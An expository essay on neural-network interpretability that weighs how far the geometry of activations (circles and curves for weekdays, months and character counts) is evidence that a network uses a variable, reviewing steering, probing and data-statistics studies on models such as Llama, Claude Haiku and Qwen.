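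How strongly a circle in the activations suggests that a network uses a cyclic variable depends on how often circles also appear in networks that don't use one. Suppose 100 of 200 networks use a cyclic variable, and a circle appears in 90 of those and 60 of the others. Of the 150 networks with a circle, 90 use a cyclic variable, so finding a circle raises the probability only from 50% to 60%. Finding no circle is more informative, because only 10 of the 50 networks without one use a cyclic variable, which lowers the probability to 20%.

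These figures apply to a researcher who knows nothing about use. To measure the independent weight of geometry, we have to compare networks with the same test results. Suppose 100 networks have passed every test for use, and 80 of them actually use a cyclic variable. If a circle appears in 72 of those 80 and in 12 of the other 20, finding one raises the probability that a network uses the variable from 80% to 72/84, or about 86%. But the circle may be what caused the other 20 to pass. If it appears in 18 of them, the probability stays at 72/90, or 80%, and the circle has no independent weight.

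"All the evidence about use" could also mean every fact about use, including those no one has tested. If use defines the encoding, someone who knew exactly how the later layers work would already know whether the claim is true and would learn nothing more from the circle. Real tests are never that complete, so even someone who accepts the definition can treat a circle as a sign of something the tests missed. Someone who would still give geometry weight after learning every fact about use has to think that geometry is part of what representation is.

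### What geometry offers before anyone finds a consumer

A researcher can plot activation patterns without knowing which later process reads them. *How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a description can separate two jobs in a small network. The method measures how a pattern moves when the input changes slightly. On a circle around the origin, the pattern (1, 0) moves along (0, 1), perpendicular to the direction in which it points. On a straight ray from the origin, the pattern (3, 3) moves along (1, 1), the direction in which it already points. If we split each pattern into a part along its directions of movement and a perpendicular remainder, rays should end up in the moving part and circles in the remainder.

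Mackey and colleagues trained a network to add numbers modulo 53, so that 50 + 5 gives 2, and to reproduce a list of eight other numbers. Networks typically do this kind of addition with circles. The researchers used the inputs and the earlier layers, without using the later ones, to split each activation pattern into a moving part and a remainder. Keeping only the moving part preserved the reproduction of the list but reduced addition accuracy to chance. Keeping only the remainder preserved the addition but badly damaged the reproduction. The network was a favourable case, with nearly perfect circles and enough dimensions to keep the two jobs apart, and the split was noisier when the team estimated it from neighbouring activations alone. Still, the researchers correctly predicted from the geometry which part did which job before the removals confirmed it.

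Geometry also limits what the next layer can easily read. Suppose the patterns for the seven days lie in order on a circle in a plane. A unit that applies a threshold to a weighted sum amounts to a straight line across the plane, which cuts the circle into two arcs. The unit can separate the weekend from the other days, but not Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest. If the seven patterns were perpendicular instead, one unit could pick out any group of days. So if someone claims that a single unit in the next layer picks out those three days from the circle, we can reject the claim without an intervention.

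The shape affects learning too. A comparing unit that learns from the odd numbers on the half-circle will also work on the even ones, because these lie in between. If the hundred patterns were all perpendicular, learning from 1 and 3 would not help the unit with 2.

Geometry's third advantage is that it might limit arbitrary recodings. Unrestricted alignment maps can match a network to any algorithm that solves its task, although Sutter and colleagues found that simpler maps sufficed as training went on. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, suggest fitting curves to the activations a network naturally produces and using positions along these curves as the variables. This would exclude a map that shuffles the numbers on the half-circle.

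But to justify a restriction of this kind, we need a reason to think that distances between activations matter to the network. In the dots network, (3, 1) and (2, 2) are about 1.4 apart, yet both give an output of 4. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, argue that two activations with the same effect on the output should count as zero distance apart. This is a sensible way to measure distance for controlling a model. But distances defined this way depend on how the network uses its activations, so they can't serve as a separate check on claims about use.

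### Steering Llama along a curve

Wurgaft and colleagues made the most direct attempt to connect geometry with behaviour, using the language model Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and recorded activations in layer 28 of 32. They averaged the activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages. They did the same for the model's outputs, treating each output as a list of probabilities for the seven days and for any other answer. They repeated this for months, letters and ages.

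The team then checked whether concepts that are far apart along the activation curve are also far apart along the output curve, and compared this with straight-line distances between the activations. They also steered the model by replacing its activation with a series of points on a path from one concept to another. To measure how unnatural the resulting outputs were, they calculated −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ) between each output and the nearest point on the output curve, then added these values up along the path. This quantity is 0 when two lists of probabilities p and q are identical and grows as they overlap less.

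| Concept | Correlation with output distances: along the curve | Correlation: straight lines | Unnaturalness: steering along the curve | Unnaturalness: steering in a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

When the team steered along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. When it steered along a straight path, probability tended to jump between days that aren't neighbours.

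The correlations are less impressive than they look. Oozeer and colleagues point out that the method requires the researcher to label the concepts, put them in order and decide whether the curve closes into a loop. Suppose the seven weekday patterns were all perpendicular and equally long. They would all be the same straight-line distance apart, so they wouldn't form a circle in calendar order. But a closed curve drawn through them in that order would still put Monday one step from Tuesday and three steps from Thursday. If the outputs were also equally spaced, distances along the two curves would correlate perfectly. So the weekday correlation of 0.89 for straight-line distances is better evidence of a circle than the 0.99 for distances along the curves, because it doesn't depend on a curve the researchers drew through the activations.

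The steering results have a similar weakness. A curve from Monday to Thursday passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, so we would expect the model to give those answers along the way. Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, which is harder to pass. They chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it. Many different activations could have done so, but the ones they found followed the activation curve fairly well, with an R² of 0.77 for weekdays, compared with 0.42 for a straight path. For ages, the figures were only 0.47 and 0.24. The search was limited to the 32 directions in which the activations vary most, which probably made natural-looking paths easier to find.

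Even a perfect result would not show that geometry has independent weight. Steering experiments change an activation and measure what the rest of the model does with it, so they are tests of use. The layer is also close to the output, and the answers are the concepts on the curve, so we would expect activations there to resemble the answers they are about to produce. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that the geometry of the concepts appears directly in the tasks' outputs, and that they have not yet tested variables in the middle of a computation. A more demanding experiment would measure the shape in an early layer, use it to predict how an untested consumer would behave, and check whether that prediction is more accurate than one based on existing tests of use.

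In another experiment, on a small video model, distances along the activation curve correlated at 0.99 with distances in behaviour, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. But the team calculated the behaviour from distances between activations rather than from the frames the model predicted, so the two measures were not independent.

Oozeer and colleagues tried the same four language tasks with distances learned from the model's outputs, and needed neither labels for individual prompts nor a curve fixed in advance. Their paths were more natural than the earlier ones for weekdays and months but not for letters and ages, so it is too early to say whether the shape of the activations is a better guide to steering than their effects.

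### Computing with a curve and computing with a line

Gurnee and colleagues found the best example of a model using curvature in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To predict when a line will break in text with a fixed line width, the model compares the number of characters so far in the line with the width of earlier lines. It represents both quantities on twisting curves.

A curve helps an attention head detect when a line is nearly full. Suppose a count of i characters sits at an angle of 2i degrees on a circle, and a line width of k characters sits at 2k degrees. The head's score for the pair is their dot product, cos(2k° − 2i°), which is highest when the line is full. If the head first rotates the count by 10 degrees, the score becomes cos(2k° − 2i° − 10°), which is highest when five characters remain. With a single number for each quantity, the product would be i × k, which keeps growing as the line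 gets longer instead of peaking near the end.

Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do something very similar. Before the transformation, the patterns for counts and widths were only weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Afterwards, the similarity was close to 1 for counts slightly below the line width. Several heads rotate the curve by different amounts, and their combined output could distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, which one of them alone could not do. The model later places the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't.

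The curved geometry was a better guide to how the model stored the character count than a linear probe, whose R² of 0.985 could easily have suggested a line. The team found the relevant heads by tracing how features in the model influenced one another, and the curves then helped show what those heads do. In a random head from the same layer, the team found almost no alignment between the two curves. That head receives the same activations as the others, so the curves alone could not have shown which heads compare them.

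Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by contrast, compares numbers mainly along lines, although they too lie on a curve. Hindupur and colleagues found that it first brings the two numbers together in a sum:

x = v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂)

Here y₁ and y₂ are the numbers, v₁ and v₂ are two nearly perpendicular directions, and f₁ and f₂ determine how far each number extends along its direction. The sum lies in a plane within the 3,584-dimensional activation space. Moving the activations within this plane changed the model's answer as the team predicted, and the model used a similar sum for three numbers. The experiments show that these directions are enough to change the answer, but they don't show that the model needs them or ignores the rest of the curve. They also concern concepts with a natural order, so they don't settle how models handle cycles.

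Hindupur and colleagues contrast a "crystal-like" view, in which a computation must respect the whole shape, with a "clay-like" view, in which different operations can use different parts of it. Haiku's line-breaking fits the crystal-like view better, and Qwen's comparison fits the clay-like one. Both models use the order of the numbers along the curve, but good evidence that the curvature matters to the task exists only for Haiku. A curve is therefore better evidence that a network uses an ordered quantity than that it uses the curvature.

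### Circles that come from the data

Where shapes in activations come from affects how often they appear without the use they suggest. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace many of them to patterns in text. For example, the names of months that are closer in the calendar appear near each other more often, and to a good approximation the frequency depends only on the interval between the months.

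A small example shows how this produces a circle. Suppose a model needs one vector for each season, and the dot product of two vectors has to match how strongly the seasons are associated in text. Let the association be 2 for a season with itself, 1 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones. These vectors work:

- spring (1, 1, 0)
- summer (1, 0, 1)
- autumn (1, −1, 0)
- winter (1, 0, −1)

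The first entry is the same in all four vectors, and the other two space the seasons evenly around a circle. Any other set of vectors with the same dot products is a rotated or reflected copy of this one. The circle follows from the table of associations, so the model doesn't have to calculate anything about seasons to produce it.

Karkada and colleagues prove a general version of this result. It predicts closed loops for months and open, rippled curves for years, and these predictions closely match the internal activations of large language models. They also match word embeddings from simpler models, which give each word a single vector based on the words that occur near it and have no later layers that could do calendar arithmetic.

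Even after the team deleted all the information about which months occur near each other, embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still put the months in a circle. A handful of other words tied to the time of year, such as "ski" and "beach", was enough to reconstruct the order of the months. So showing that the months rarely occur together doesn't rule out word co-occurrence as the explanation for a circle.

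In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues found the same circle in an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage from Wikipedia. When the network compressed this into 1,000 numbers, the patterns for the months formed a circle. When it could use more numbers, those patterns became perpendicular to each other and the circle disappeared, though the patterns for Roman numerals still lay in order. The data and the task were the same each time, so the shape depended partly on how much the network had to compress.

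The autoencoder makes some use of the circle. The pattern for "December" helps to reconstruct "Christmas" because the two words often occur together. But this relies on an association between words, not on a position in a cycle that one could add to or subtract from. The circle is therefore a poor guide to how the network uses it.

Packing alone can also produce more complicated curves. Gurnee and colleagues simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its near neighbours and repelled the rest. The points settled into a rippled curve like the one for character counts, although nothing in the simulation used the curve. In the running-maximum model, the embeddings stayed curved even when Hindupur and colleagues changed the output layer so that it no longer needed the extra dimensions.

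Prieto and colleagues propose separating the two origins by calling a feature presence-coding if a linear classifier can detect a discrete property, and value-coding if a linear probe can recover a continuous quantity. Presence-coding features should form a circle only if the data are correlated and space is limited. Value-coding features can form one because the task requires the quantity. To test this, the team trained networks on tasks in which no pair of inputs occurred together more often than any other. One network was trained to give the direction from one American city to another. It developed a map of the cities, and a probe trained on some of them could locate others with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the activation directions for the coordinates reduced accuracy from about 98% to 93%, while removing them reduced it to 22%.

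The definitions resemble property encoding and variable encoding, but they concern what a probe can recover. The half-circle meets both definitions, since its hundred detectors are linear and a weighted sum of its coordinates predicts the numbers with an R² of about 0.985. The test for correlations is more useful. If circles appeared in only 5 instead of 60 of the 100 networks that don't use a cyclic variable, finding one would raise the probability that a network uses such a variable from 50% to about 95% (90/95). So a circle is much stronger evidence when the data offer no other explanation for it.

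Language models can also form new shapes within a prompt. Wurgaft and colleagues gave Llama long sequences of words produced by a random walk on an invented five-by-five grid. The activations came to form a sheet that matched the grid, and steering along one side of the sheet changed the predicted position in that direction only. Training text can't have contained this arrangement of words, but the prompt did, because neighbouring words on the grid followed one another. The prompt's statistics may therefore still explain the shape, and steering is again needed to test whether the model uses it.

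### Large components and used ones

The most visible part of a network's activation geometry may not be the most important. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to classify two features of its input, an easy one that a weighted sum could detect and a hard one that required non-linear processing. The network classified both perfectly on new inputs, but in the last layer before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the activations and the hard one for about 5%.

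A downstream consumer can compensate for a difference in variance between features. Suppose one unit is 10 or −10 depending on the easy feature, and another is 1 or −1 depending on the hard one. The easy feature accounts for 100/101 of the variance, about 99%. But an output weight of 0.1 for the easy unit and 1 for the hard one gives both features the same influence on the output. Someone who plotted only the main direction of variation would miss the hard feature, which has half of that influence.

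Part of the bias arises because networks usually learn easy features first. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. A network can also compute a hard feature in several dissimilar ways, which spreads the feature's variance over more directions. This also affects comparisons between networks. In some cases, networks trained on the same hard tasks looked less similar to one another than to networks trained on easier tasks.

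Lampinen and colleagues mention homomorphic encryption as a more extreme case. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so the stored patterns can look like noise even though the calculation is exactly right. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that variance is a poor measure of importance, not that researchers should stop studying representations.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) show in *Not all solutions are created equal* how freely geometry can vary while behaviour stays the same. They study linear networks with two layers of weights, W₁ and W₂, whose output is W₂W₁x. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, can change the middle layer's activations but not the output, because Q⁻¹ and Q cancel. In one example, they chose weights that arranged the activation patterns for a set of items in the shape of an elephant, without affecting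 performance. Similar representations can also support different functions.

We can do the same to the dots network by making the first unit ten times the number of red dots and the second a tenth of the number of blue dots, with output weights of 0.1 and 10. A picture with three red dots and one blue dot now gives (30, 0.1) instead of (3, 1), and the output is still 3 + 1 = 4. But the activations for pictures that differ only in their number of blue dots, which used to be well apart, now nearly coincide.

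Using this freedom can make a network more sensitive to noise in its weights, which is a reason to take geometry into account. Suppose noise adds 0.1 to each output weight. The original network then outputs 1.1 × 3 + 1.1 × 1 = 4.4, an error of 0.4. The altered network outputs 0.2 × 30 + 10.1 × 0.1 = 7.01, an error of about 3. Braun and colleagues prove that linear networks robust to such noise must have representations whose similarities depend on the task. Robustness to input noise doesn't have this effect, and neither does good performance on new data.

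Geometry should therefore be more informative about brains, if their connections are noisy, and about artificial networks whose training keeps weights and activations small. Even then, it reflects the task as a whole, which is nearly the same as reflecting use when the network has a single output layer. But in a language model with thousands of consumers, the same geometry could reflect how any one of them uses the activations, or the statistics of the text.

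### A guide, evidence or part of representation

The most cautious position is that geometry is only a source of hypotheses. On this view, Gurnee and colleagues' curves were useful because they suggested what the attention heads might be doing, but the curves added no evidence once the team had examined the heads. This fits most of the research, in which researchers settled the question of use by examining weights and running interventions. But it is hard to maintain that geometry is a good guide and yet no evidence, because if hypotheses based on shapes succeed more often than guesses, a shape makes its hypothesis more likely. A defender of the cautious position can claim only that the shape adds no evidence after its hypothesis has been tested.

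Activation geometry deserves some weight because intervention tests are imperfect. An intervention can miss a state that has a backup, or produce an effect through a direction that is dormant on natural inputs. Geometry helps expose the second mistake, because natural activations don't vary along the dormant direction. If two interventions change the output equally, we should trust the one along a direction in which activations naturally vary. Even for this purpose, geometry isn't reliable, since Liu and Chen found that distance from natural activations sometimes did worse than chance at identifying false successes.

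At the other extreme, geometry could be part of what representation is. On this view, the half-circle encodes a quantity even if nothing reads it, because its patterns are in the same order as the numbers. This gives a definite answer where the use criterion gives none. However, it also implies that a word embedding represents the months as a cyclic quantity even if it does no calendar arithmetic. The two dots networks are also a problem for this view. They give the same output for every picture, but the distances between their activations differ greatly, so they would have to represent the dots differently. One could avoid this by measuring distances through the outputs, as Oozeer and colleagues do, or by counting only structure that the network exploits, but in both cases use would determine the geometry.

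The middle position, that geometry is evidence which other findings can outweigh, seems the most defensible. Under it, a circle can get little weight when word statistics would produce one anyway, and much more when they would not. Geometry can also matter most where tests of use are weakest, as in a brain region that researchers can record from but not manipulate. The rates in the example of the 200 networks were invented. Researchers could measure real ones by training many networks on the same data, giving only some of them a task that needs the cyclic variable, and counting how often the circle appears in each group.
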